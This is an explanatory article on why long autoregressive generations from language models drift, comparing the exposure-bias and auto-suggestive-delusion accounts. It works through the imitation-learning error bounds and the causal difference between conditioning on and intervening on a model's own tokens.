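# Exposure bias or auto-suggestive delusion: why long autoregressive generations drift

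## How generated text drifts, and the two explanations

Exposure bias and auto-suggestive delusion are two explanations of why text from a language model tends to go wrong as it gets longer. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text and adding it to what came before. Each prediction therefore depends on what the model has already written, including its mistakes. According to the exposure-bias account, the text drifts because the model learned from other people's text and has had no practice in continuing from its own errors. According to the delusion account, it drifts because the model predicts as if its own words were evidence about a writer who knew something, when there was no such writer.

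The piece the model adds is a token, a word or a fragment of one. Given a prefix, meaning all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The chain rule of probability turns these single predictions into a probability for a whole text of n tokens:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The rule is an identity, so a model that got every factor right would also get the probabilities of whole texts right. To produce a text, the program draws x₁ from the first factor, adds it to the prefix, draws x₂ from the second, and continues until it draws an end marker. This is called autoregressive generation. The model cannot go back and change a token, so it can only correct a mistake by writing a correction later in the text.

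Training uses the same factors. The developer takes a text that somebody has written and adjusts the model to lower the loss

L = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],

which is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that really came next. The prefix in every term is the true one. If the text reads "the paper is by Chen" and the model had put most of its probability on "Maxwell", the loss goes up, but the next prediction starts from "Chen" all the same. The name for this is teacher forcing. In free-running generation the model has no true text to fall back on, and "Maxwell", once drawn, stays in the prefix.

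### What drift looks like

Drift means that a generation gets worse, or moves away from what the user asked for, as it gets longer. The crudest form is repetition, which was already familiar in the language models of the late 2010s and has come back with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran open reasoning models on problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. When decoding always chose the most probable token, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses. Its teacher, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. In one trace, the small model was pairing up letters and ended up endlessly restating how to form a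 pair. When the researchers gave the teacher the same prefix, cut off just before the final loop, it continued with the problem, so a prefix that makes one model loop need not do the same to another.

Incoherence is harder to spot, because each sentence may be passable even when no single person could mean all of them. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) includes a sample from a version of GPT-3 in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese until after their mother died, then remembers her always making it when they were a child.

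Models also defend their earlier mistakes. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions where a wrong answer needs a false claim to support it. Asked whether 9677 is prime, which it is, GPT-4 answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). Asked separately, it denied that 13 is a factor. Across three sets of 500 questions, both models gave a yes or no before any working in more than 95% of their answers. In a fresh session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false supporting claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Telling the models to think step by step made wrong answers much rarer, but when GPT-4 still went wrong, it nearly always made a false claim that it would reject if asked about it separately.

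A model's manner or character can change too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies a direction in a network's internal activity that has the usual helpful-assistant character at one end. In its experiment, GPT-5 played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with Qwen 3 32B, 100 on each of several topics. Qwen stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI self-awareness. The limit on turns was the same for every topic, so the number of turns alone does not explain the difference. The model's own output cannot be the only cause either, because the simulated user supplied half the turns.

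### The hidden author

The delusion account also relies on the idea of a hidden variable, a fact that influenced a text but does not appear in it. People wrote most of the training text, and they knew things they did not write down. For example, someone who reviews a kettle has usually boiled water in it, and someone who cites a paper has usually seen its title page. A model that can infer such facts from the text will predict the next words better.

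Andreas argues that language models infer from a prefix the beliefs and aims of whoever would have written it. Andreas illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia in which each article has one author, of type A, B or O. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without labelling the authors. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy, although the network was trained only to predict the next statement. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this idea to chat assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that training on raw text produces a model that can simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant,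 whose next words the model continues to predict. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains.

The inference in the toy encyclopedia is ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose that the two sets of statements are equally large and do not overlap, and that authors pick from their set at random. An A-statement at the head of an article then rules out a B-type author, and it is twice as likely from an A-type author as from an O-type one. The probabilities move from one third each to 2/3 for A and 1/3 for O. After five A-statements in a row, A stands at 32/33. In general, with θ for the hidden author,

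P(next token | prefix) = Σ P(next token | θ, prefix) · P(θ | prefix),

where the sum runs over all possible authors. The prediction is an average over authors, weighted by how probable the prefix makes each one. Nobody programs this sum into a language model; training fits the left-hand side directly, and a good fit behaves as if the sum were there.

In free-running generation, though, the model's part of the prefix has no author. Andreas imagines a model that has produced "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to draw "sentient". From there on, plausible text is whatever someone who believes rutabagas are sentient would write, even though the word came from an unlikely draw and not from anyone's belief.

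### One example, two explanations

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give a simpler example in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. Someone asks a model about a research paper. The model spreads its probability for the author's name over many candidates, and "Maxwell" is sampled. From the next token on, the prefix contains the claim that Maxwell wrote the paper, and the model continues as if that were true. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but models do sample wrong answers while the right one is still fairly likely. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) covers 18 models, and in their instruction-trained versions between 16% and 47% of false answers came at a point where the correct answer still had at least a fifth of the probability.

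Exposure bias explains the Maxwell case by the unfamiliar prefix. The training texts about this paper named its true author, and teacher forcing restored that name before every later prediction, so the model never trained on a text that describes this paper and credits it to Maxwell. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) describe how errors then compound. A bad token makes the prefix unfamiliar, which makes the model's predictions worse, and the next bad token moves the prefix further from anything a human would have written. On this view, the model sticks with Maxwell because it has learned no good way to take a name back.

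Auto-suggestive delusion attributes drift to the model treating its own output as evidence, as it rightly does with other people's text. Suppose the model gives "Maxwell" a 20% probability of being a paper's author, and people who name a paper's author are right 95% of the time. Reading "by Maxwell" in someone's text should then raise the probability that Maxwell wrote the paper from about 20% to 95%, and training teaches the model to make this update. But if the model sampled the name from its own 20% prediction, the name is not evidence of who wrote the paper, and the probability should stay at 20%. The model's later predictions move to 95% anyway, because sampled names look the same in the prefix as names written by people.

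Both explanations predict the same text. The prefix is too strange under exposure bias and too ordinary under auto-suggestive delusion, and it can be both, since "by Maxwell" is a normal phrase but never appeared with this paper in training. The snowballing results also fit both explanations. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims, so ignorance was mostly not the cause. But the same pattern would appear if a model could do the arithmetic and predicted badly after its own errors, or if its predictions treated a bare "No" as written by somebody who had checked. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models learn to continue consistently with whatever the context contains, and suggested training on examples in which an apology and a correction follow a wrong answer, which would make sense under either explanation.

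Douglas and colleagues point to a difference between the two explanations. They argue that a larger model trained on more of the same text would still fall into the delusion, because the delusion doesn't come from a failure to predict the training data. A single conversation about Maxwell isn't enough to test this claim.

### Where the two terms come from

Two 2015 papers described exposure bias in recurrent networks, then the standard kind of neural network for text. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) warned that an early mistake can put a model in a state that didn't occur in training, after which errors build up fast. Its remedy, scheduled sampling, mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named the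 problem exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to true text and never to its own predictions. Both papers acknowledged earlier versions of the idea in research on sequences of decisions, where a few early mistakes can also spoil everything after them. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) applies the term to small reasoning models that learn from a larger model's written-out solutions. It also reports a reversed form, in which the larger model supervises text that the small one wrote, and the larger model's predictions shift further from their usual pattern as that text gets longer.

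The delusion account comes from the theory of agents that act in an unknown environment. In *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, Ortega and Braun (2009) argued that an agent should learn from what it observes and from the effects of its actions, but not from the mere fact that it acted. Their example is a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses it to simulate more. She would not treat the simulated data as new evidence about the source, because they only reflect the beliefs she formed from the real data.

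Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) applied the argument to large sequence models in *Shaking the foundations* and supplied the term auto-suggestive delusion. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. For language models, they take the hidden variable to be anything about the human writer that the words do not reveal, such as an intention or a mood. But they note that a model loses little by treating its own words as evidence when the visible text already determines the hidden variable.

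### Two other causes

Some drift may have a cause outside both explanations, such as the sampling settings, which control how a program picks a token from the model's probabilities. The most important setting is the temperature. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked.

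Pipis and colleagues show how greedy decoding can produce a loop. Suppose that at some step the training text moves forward 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time, and that the model cannot distinguish the right way forward from four wrong ones. Its best prediction gives each of the five a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 and returning to the start 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the most probable option, so it returns to the start every time. Such a loop can begin from a familiar prefix, without any inference about an author. However, Pipis and colleagues add that repeated text makes further repetition more probable, and either explanation could account for that effect.

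Decoding settings strongly affect repetition. When Arora and colleagues had the older model GPT-2 continue encyclopedia passages, their measure of repeated four-token sequences was 0.90 with greedy decoding and 0.19 with sampling at temperature 1. But temperature seems to have little effect on how often models defend an early error. When Zhang and colleagues raised it to 0.6 and then 0.9, both models made about as many errors as before and defended them about as often.

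The other rival cause is the loss of accuracy on long inputs. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) gathers evidence that models of several designs follow their instructions less well as a conversation lengthens. One suggested reason is attention decay. The network weighs earlier tokens against each other when it predicts the next one, so an instruction at the top can get less weight as the text grows. This could happen even if a careful human had written all the later text. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) also reports the much-cited result that LLaMA-2-70B drifted from its assigned character within eight rounds of conversation. But the model was talking to itself, so input length and the amount of self-written text grew together. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to compare prefixes of equal length, with and without the model's own mistakes,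 at the same sampling settings.

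## Proofs about compounding error

The proofs behind the exposure-bias account come from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation and then lets it act alone. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, uses a racing game to show what can go wrong. The program learned to steer from screenshots paired with a human driver's steering. It predicted the driver's choices about as well on recordings held back from training as on the training recordings. Yet it failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra training data fixed this. A small error took the car off the centre line, where the screen looked unlike most of the training images, so the program's next choice was worse and the car moved further out.

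### The T² bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how much harm this can do. Suppose a task has T steps and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The learner makes a mistake whenever it does something the expert would not. Let eₜ be the probability of a mistake at step t in the situations that the expert reaches, and let e be the average of eₜ over all steps. A developer can estimate e using only recordings of the expert.

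Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation that the expert reaches. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ. From then on the proof assumes the worst, which is that the learner gets every remaining step wrong. That costs at most T mistakes, so

expected mistakes ≤ T · (e₁ + e₂ + … ) = T · Te = T²e.

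With e = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the expected number of mistakes would be Te = 0.1, or one in ten runs, if mistakes stayed isolated. The bound is T²e = 100. A learner can reach this bound if all the risk is at the first step, where it goes wrong in one run in ten, and it never recovers, so it makes mistakes at all 1,000 steps of that run. If the risk is the same at every step and the learner still never recovers, the expected number is about 48.

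Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an older example by Kääriäinen that is closer to text, because the learner predicts each output of a sequence from the output before it. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4e) + 1/2,

which comes to about 47 for the same numbers. This is what happens in a sequence of yes-or-no outputs where one slip reverses every later output until another slip reverses them back.

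The bound is useful only when e is well below 1/T. With an error rate of 1% over 1,000 steps, it allows 10,000 mistakes, ten times the number of steps. It can also be far too high when mistakes do no lasting harm. Bagnell notes that T stands for how long one mistake can propagate, which may be much shorter than the whole task.

A milder bound than Ross and Bagnell's holds for tasks where recovery is possible. Suppose that after any single wrong action the expert could take over and finish with at most u extra mistakes. Ross and colleagues proved that the learner then makes at most uTe extra mistakes, where e is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself. If an expert can get back on course within a few steps, u does not depend on T, and the total grows only in proportion to length. In the racing game, u is small because a good driver can easily steer back to the centre line. But the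 program had hardly ever seen a driver do this, and its error rate was much higher near the edge of the road than on the recordings. Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger, in which the expert shows what to do in situations the learner has reached itself.

### Why teacher forcing is behaviour cloning

Arora and colleagues showed that these results apply to language models by describing text generation as imitation learning. The situation is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the new situation is the old prefix with that token added. The expert is whatever process wrote the training text. Teacher forcing trains the model only on the expert's prefixes, so it is behaviour cloning.

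The losses also match. Let q be the true probability of a token given the prefix, and P the model's probability. Arora and colleagues define the imitation loss at each step as the average of log(q/P) over the tokens that the expert might write next. This equals the teacher-forcing loss minus a quantity that depends only on q. Training cannot change q, so the same model minimises both losses. If e is the average imitation loss per token on human-written prefixes, the total imitation loss over T tokens of free-running generation lies between Te, if errors do not accumulate, and T²e. Arora and colleagues based their experimental measure of accumulated error on this range.

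The upper limit carries over only if the loss at each step is at least as large as the probability of a mistake. This assumption fits text poorly, because a driver at a bend has roughly one right action, while a writer usually has many good next words. A model with exactly the right probabilities would have zero loss, yet it would often pick a different word from the writer's. T²e therefore describes how fast the gap between model and writer can grow, rather than the number of wrong words.

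Recovery also differs between text and driving. A car that returns to the centre line is back in a familiar situation, but a language model has to recover with its error still in the prefix.

### The exponential argument

A simpler argument has become better known. In lecture slides, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun (2024) takes e to be the probability that any one token leads out of the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

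P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Slides from a lecture he gave two months later show the correct answers as a small tree inside the tree of all possible token sequences, and a sequence that leaves the small tree cannot return to it.

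The same formula can be turned around to find how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives

n = ln s / ln p.

For even odds of success (s = 0.5), a task can be 69 steps long at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps long at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue for optimism, because this gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy makes the achievable task ten times as long.

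The exponential argument doesn't involve exposure bias, though it is often presented as an example of it. Its formula assumes the same error rate at every token, whatever the prefix. For a human typist who hits a wrong key once in a hundred strokes, the chance of an error-free text also falls exponentially with length. The formula counts a text as failed after one error, whereas the T² bound counts the errors that follow. With e = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the chance of a run without any mistakes is still 90%. The worst case is an average of 100 mistakes per run, all of them in the other 10% of runs.

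### Independent errors

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and LeCun has acknowledged this. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a later slide that adds the words "assuming independence of errors". According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun also called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the assumption makes long texts look worse than they are. They divide tokens into a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical turns, and a majority that the surrounding text makes easy to predict. With k key tokens among n, their formula is

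P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_non, the error rate on the easy tokens, approaches zero as context builds up. If k stops growing at some point, reliability stops falling too. If k grows like the logarithm of n, reliability falls like a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay.

Whether the decay is exponential depends on how k grows with n, and there is little evidence on that. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is fixed, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the others, a text of 1,000 tokens would be correct about 40% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens about 0.01% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows more slowly than n. They describe their framework as a synthesis, not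 a derivation, and note that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

They also point out that taking a majority vote over several sampled answers raised accuracy on grade-school math problems by 17.9 percentage points, which they think independent errors could not explain. This argument is less convincing, because voting would help even if errors occurred at random, since right answers would agree while wrong answers would often differ.

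Errors can also depend on each other in a way that makes long texts worse. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without writing out any working. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect at the first step. If their accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, they would have had a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the formula overestimated the chance of a flawless run here.

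*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how this could happen. Suppose that each step fails with probability q when everything before it is correct, and that earlier failures add to this in proportion to a number c. The probability of failure at step t is then roughly

q · (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹.

With q = 0.1% and c = 0.05, the error rate reaches about 1.1% by step 50. The paper offers this as intuition and does not fit q or c to any model. Here, unlike in LeCun's formula, earlier errors raise the error rate. Either explanation of drift could account for c. Past errors might make the prefix unfamiliar, or they might be evidence of a writer who makes errors.

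### No recovery

The exponential formula also assumes that a model never recovers. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this by inserting errors into models' reasoning and letting the models continue. Every model corrected some of the errors, including models whose developers had not advertised this ability. After one planted mistake, a model wrote that the problem gave a discount of 30%, not 50%, and recalculated. But average success still fell by 78.1% for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and by 41.7% for larger ones. Only the reasoning model R1 had no meaningful loss.

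Even a modest chance of recovering from errors can keep a long text mostly on track. Suppose that at each step, a correct text goes wrong with probability e, and a text that has gone wrong recovers with probability r. The probability of being off track then approaches e/(e + r) as the text gets longer. If e = 1% and r = 20%, this limit is just under 5%. LeCun's argument assumes r = 0, which makes the limit 100%.

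Exponential decay does return under stricter conditions, as Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves. Majumdar counts a text as acceptable if it stays within some distance of a reference answer. The distance can measure meaning, so paraphrases need not count as errors. The proof requires that at every step there is at least a probability e of a token that breaks the limit by itself, and that later tokens never reduce the distance. Then

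P(acceptable) ≤ γ · exp(−en),

where γ is at most 1 and becomes smaller as earlier errors make later ones more likely. For small e this is close to LeCun's formula, but it now has explicit conditions. The requirement that distance never shrinks rules out the corrections that models do sometimes make. Majumdar also shows that a checker that finds errors and resets the text can slow the decay. This suits program code, where many errors show up locally, better than poetry, where a word's fitness may depend on lines not yet written.

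### When length does no harm

The T² bound assumes a given error rate e. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied what training achieves and found that the logarithmic loss does better than the old analysis suggested. By the chain rule, the losses on single tokens add up to the loss on the whole text, so teacher forcing fits the model to whole texts even though it works one token at a time.

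To measure how far the model's texts are from the expert's, they use the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

where the sum runs over all possible texts x, and P and Q are the probabilities that the model and the expert give to each. It is 0 if they agree on everything and 2 if they never produce the same text. Suppose that training chooses among N candidate models, that one of them matches the expert exactly, and that there are m training texts. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

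D² ≤ 2 · ln(N/δ) / m.

The length T does not appear in the bound. If the expert is deterministic and each text scores between 0 and R, the model's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most 4R · D². With a million candidate models, δ = 5% and a pass-or-fail grade for each text (R = 1), about 14,000 training texts keep the shortfall to roughly 1%, whether the texts have a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand.

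Both this result and the T² bound are correct, although they seem to conflict. The old proof limits the chance of any mistake in the sequence by adding up T separate error rates. Foster and colleagues limit that chance directly. The learner and expert behave identically until they first disagree, so the probability of any disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. An error rate for whole sequences, measured on the expert's sequences, therefore also applies to the learner's own.

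The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The set of candidate models contains the expert.
- ln N does not grow with T. This is plausible when a model uses the same parameters at every position, as language models do.
- R does not grow with T. If every token earns its own points, so that R = T, the shortfall grows in proportion to length.

The guarantee is weaker for experts who are not deterministic, such as human writers. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, though it still does not grow with length if R is fixed. If R = T, the number of training texts needed can grow with T², and no imitation method can avoid this in general.

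Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design, so that a perfect match was possible. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, performance did not get noticeably worse as they raised the length from 50 to 500 steps. In the language task, however, a small version of GPT-2 had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and it fell further short of the expert as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues think that longer strings require a more complex expert, which would break the condition on ln N. They found that the expert's weights grew with string length, which is an indirect sign of complexity. Longer pieces of ordinary writing may well require a more complex expert too, since a long argument is harder to keep consistent than a sentence.

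### When no candidate model fits

No real language model can reproduce human writing exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when the set of candidates does not contain the expert. Let a be the squared Hellinger distance between the expert and the best candidate. Training with the logarithmic loss may fail to find that candidate. In some cases it settles on a model whose distance from the expert is at least of the order of

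min(1, a · T),

even with unlimited training data. The best candidate is equally good at any length, but the chosen one gets worse as texts get longer.

Suppose one training text in 10,000 is in a cipher. Model A predicts all other texts perfectly but gives each cipher token a probability of 1/1,000 when it should be close to 1. Averaged over all texts, this adds 0.0001 × ln 1,000, or about 0.0007 per token, to its loss. Model B is slightly wrong about every token in every text, which adds 0.0005 per token. B therefore has the lower loss under teacher forcing. But A would write faultless text of any length, except that it would never use the cipher, while B's small errors add up. Over 10,000 tokens they total 5, enough to make its texts clearly different from human ones.

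Rohatgi and colleagues treat error amplification and exposure bias as the same thing. But B's errors grow with length even when no prefix is unfamiliar, and B is just as inaccurate on human text as on its own. A decline in output quality with length is therefore not enough to show that a model's earlier mistakes make its later predictions less accurate.

The damage also has an upper limit. If the true probability of a token is never more than W times the probability that a candidate gives it, the loss of accuracy is at most on the order of T · log W · a, apart from errors due to limited data. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token, whatever the loss, can be worse than the best candidate by a factor that grows with T. Their worst case is extreme, with a equal to 2^−T, and they leave open whether a more realistic one exists. A method that compares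 candidates on whole texts avoids the growth, but it takes too much computation to be practical. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the growth, even for a simplified class of models.

### What the proofs have in common

In all the imitation proofs, compounding disappears as the model's prediction error goes to zero. For a fixed length, T²e goes to zero with e. Foster and colleagues' bound vanishes as training data grows, and the amplified error in Rohatgi and colleagues' result vanishes when some candidate matches the expert exactly. LeCun's formula is a partial exception because its e measures departures from correct answers, and a model that imitated people perfectly would still make their mistakes.

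The proofs show how errors can compound. How much they compound in a given model depends on three things that only experiments can measure: how often the model errs on human text, how much worse it does after an error, and how often it recovers.

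## The argument from hidden causes

Unlike the compounding errors in the imitation proofs, an auto-suggestive delusion can remain even when a model's predictions are perfect, because it comes from using those predictions to act. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate it with a small problem called prize-or-frog.

### Two boxes

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. Let θ be the number of the prize box, a the number of the box the expert opens, and o the contents of the opened box. The training records contain a and o but not θ, so half of them read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize".

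A model that fits these records exactly gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert chooses. Once it has the expert's choice, it predicts the prize with probability 1. Both predictions are right because the expert never opens the wrong box.

Now suppose the model chooses the box. It has no information about which box holds the prize, so it draws one at random from its own 50-50 prediction and gets box 1. Then it predicts the contents. In the records, "prize" always follows "box 1", so the model again gives the prize a probability of 1. The correct probability is 1/2, because a box picked at random contains the frog half the time. The model would have been just as certain after drawing box 2.

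Douglas and colleagues describe a stock trader in the same position. The trader can tell where a price is going, so they buy only before a rise and sell only before a fall. A model trained on the trades without the trader's information predicts a profit whether it buys or sells.

### Conditioning and intervening

In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The expert's diagram has an arrow from θ to a, because the expert chooses a box based on the arrangement, an arrow from θ to o, because the arrangement determines the contents, and an arrow from a to o, because what the expert finds depends on which box they open. This makes θ a confounder, a common cause of an action and its outcome. In the records, a therefore carries information about o by two routes, one direct and the other back to θ and then forward to o. When the model draws a box at random, there is no arrow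 from θ to a, so the route through θ is closed, but the model's probabilities still include it.

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use a lawn sprinkler to explain the difference between observing and intervening. Someone who sees a sprinkler running learns something about the season, and so about how much rain to expect, while someone who turns it on learns nothing about either. The pavement gets slippery in both cases.

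Treating an action as something observed is conditioning, written P(o | a). Treating it as something set from outside is intervening, written P(o | do(a)). To work out the effect of an intervention, one first writes the joint probability as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

P(θ, a, o) = P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

One then leaves out the factor for the variable that one sets. The two posteriors, meaning the probabilities of θ after the action and its outcome, are

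conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". They differ only in P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have made this choice. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, derive the same pair of formulas for longer sequences. There, the conditioning formula has one such factor for every past action, so the false evidence can build up as a model goes on acting.

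Before the box is open, the probability of a prize is an average over the two arrangements. Conditioning weights them by P(θ | a), which the choice of box 1 has already moved to 1 and 0:

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 1

Intervening keeps the original weights. This is the adjustment formula, and it restores the right answer:

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ)

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 · 1/2 + 0 · 1/2 = 1/2

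The choice of formula also affects what a model can learn afterwards. If box 1 turns out to hold the frog, the intervening formula puts the prize in box 2 with certainty. The conditioning formula gives both arrangements zero probability, which means the model's own probabilities ruled out finding the frog there. If the prize were in box 1, there would be no frog in it, and if the prize were in box 2, the expert would not have opened box 1.

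Esanu (2024), in *Scrutinizing the foundations*, describes the mistake as treating one's own action as an observation. In Esanu's example, an expert calls the firefighters only when there is a fire. A model that imitates the calls without knowing about the fires treats its own call as a sign of fire, so it keeps calling. Ortega and colleagues point to a safeguard in the brain. When the motor system sends a command, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then discount the sensations the movement causes. This may be why people cannot tickle themselves.

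### A text with two writers

In text, actions and observations are both tokens. Suppose that a user writes the first word, x₁, the model writes x₂, the user writes x₃, and the model has to predict x₄. Let θ now stand for the hidden author. A model that learned by teacher forcing treats all three words alike:

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

But x₂ came from the model, which did not know θ. Ortega and colleagues therefore remove its factor:

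P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The model's word does not disappear from this formula. It remains behind the bar in the last factor, because the user's reply makes sense only as a reply to it: a "no" from the user is evidence against whatever the model has just written. It also remains in the prediction of the next word,

P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) = Σ P(x₄ | θ, x₁, x₂, x₃) · P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃),

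so the new word can still fit the sentence. The word x₂ only stops counting as a clue to what its writer knew.

The Maxwell example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model has named Maxwell as the paper's author and the user replies, "I thought it was someone else." If users reply like this 10% of the time when Maxwell is the author and 50% of the time when he is not, the reply divides the odds on Maxwell by five. The probability that he is the author then falls from 20% to about 5% if the model's answer counts as an intervention, but only from 95% to 79% if the answer counts as evidence.

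Removing the factor would remove the delusion, but the model could still continue badly. Most of the weight would then be on writers who know that Maxwell is not the author, and the model would have to predict how such a writer continues a text that has just named him. Few training texts look like that, so exposure bias would make these predictions unreliable.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food conversation, in which the assistant's sentence about cheeseburgers enters the prefix as if someone who had read the menu had written it. The example fits only loosely. When the user asks again, the prefix contains one statement in favour of cheeseburgers and two in favour of tacos (the user's correction and the assistant's agreement). If all three counted as evidence about the menu, the assistant would normally answer "tacos". Its return to cheeseburgers makes more sense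 if the hidden variable is the kind of speaker. The assistant's earlier turns are evidence of a speaker who answers "cheeseburgers" and then repeats any correction, and such a speaker will probably do the same next time.

### When the error disappears

Conditioning and intervening agree when there is no hidden variable. If the model can see where the prize is, its choice of box adds nothing to what it knows about θ, and

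P(o | θ, a) = P(o | θ, do(a)).

The same is true if the prompt already reveals θ. For example, if a user pastes in a paper's title page, the model has little left to infer about the author.

This condition casts doubt on one of Esanu's examples, in which a chatbot compiling a reading list names Wittgenstein as the author of *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a book about him. Esanu treats the list's theme as the hidden variable, but a user who asks for references on a theme has named it, so it is not hidden. A better candidate would be whether the writer of such a list had looked the books up.

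The error also does little harm when outside evidence outweighs it. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, compare how much of the evidence about θ comes from the expert's choices and how much from the environment's responses. They expect a large delusion when the expert's choices are consistent and the responses are noisy. In their example, drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down when the road may be icy. A self-driving car that learned from them but has no forecast could take its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

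Adding noise to the two-box example shows how evidence from the model's own choice can outweigh evidence from what it sees. Suppose the expert picks the right box 90% of the time and the model gets only a glimpse of the contents, which is accurate 80% of the time. The model opens box 1, which holds the frog, and glimpses a frog. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the probability that the prize is in box 1 falls from 50% to 20%. If it conditions on its choice, the choice counts nine to one in favour of box 1 and the glimpse four to one against, so the probability rises to 69%. After a second identical choice and glimpse, conditioning gives 84%, when the probability should be 6%.

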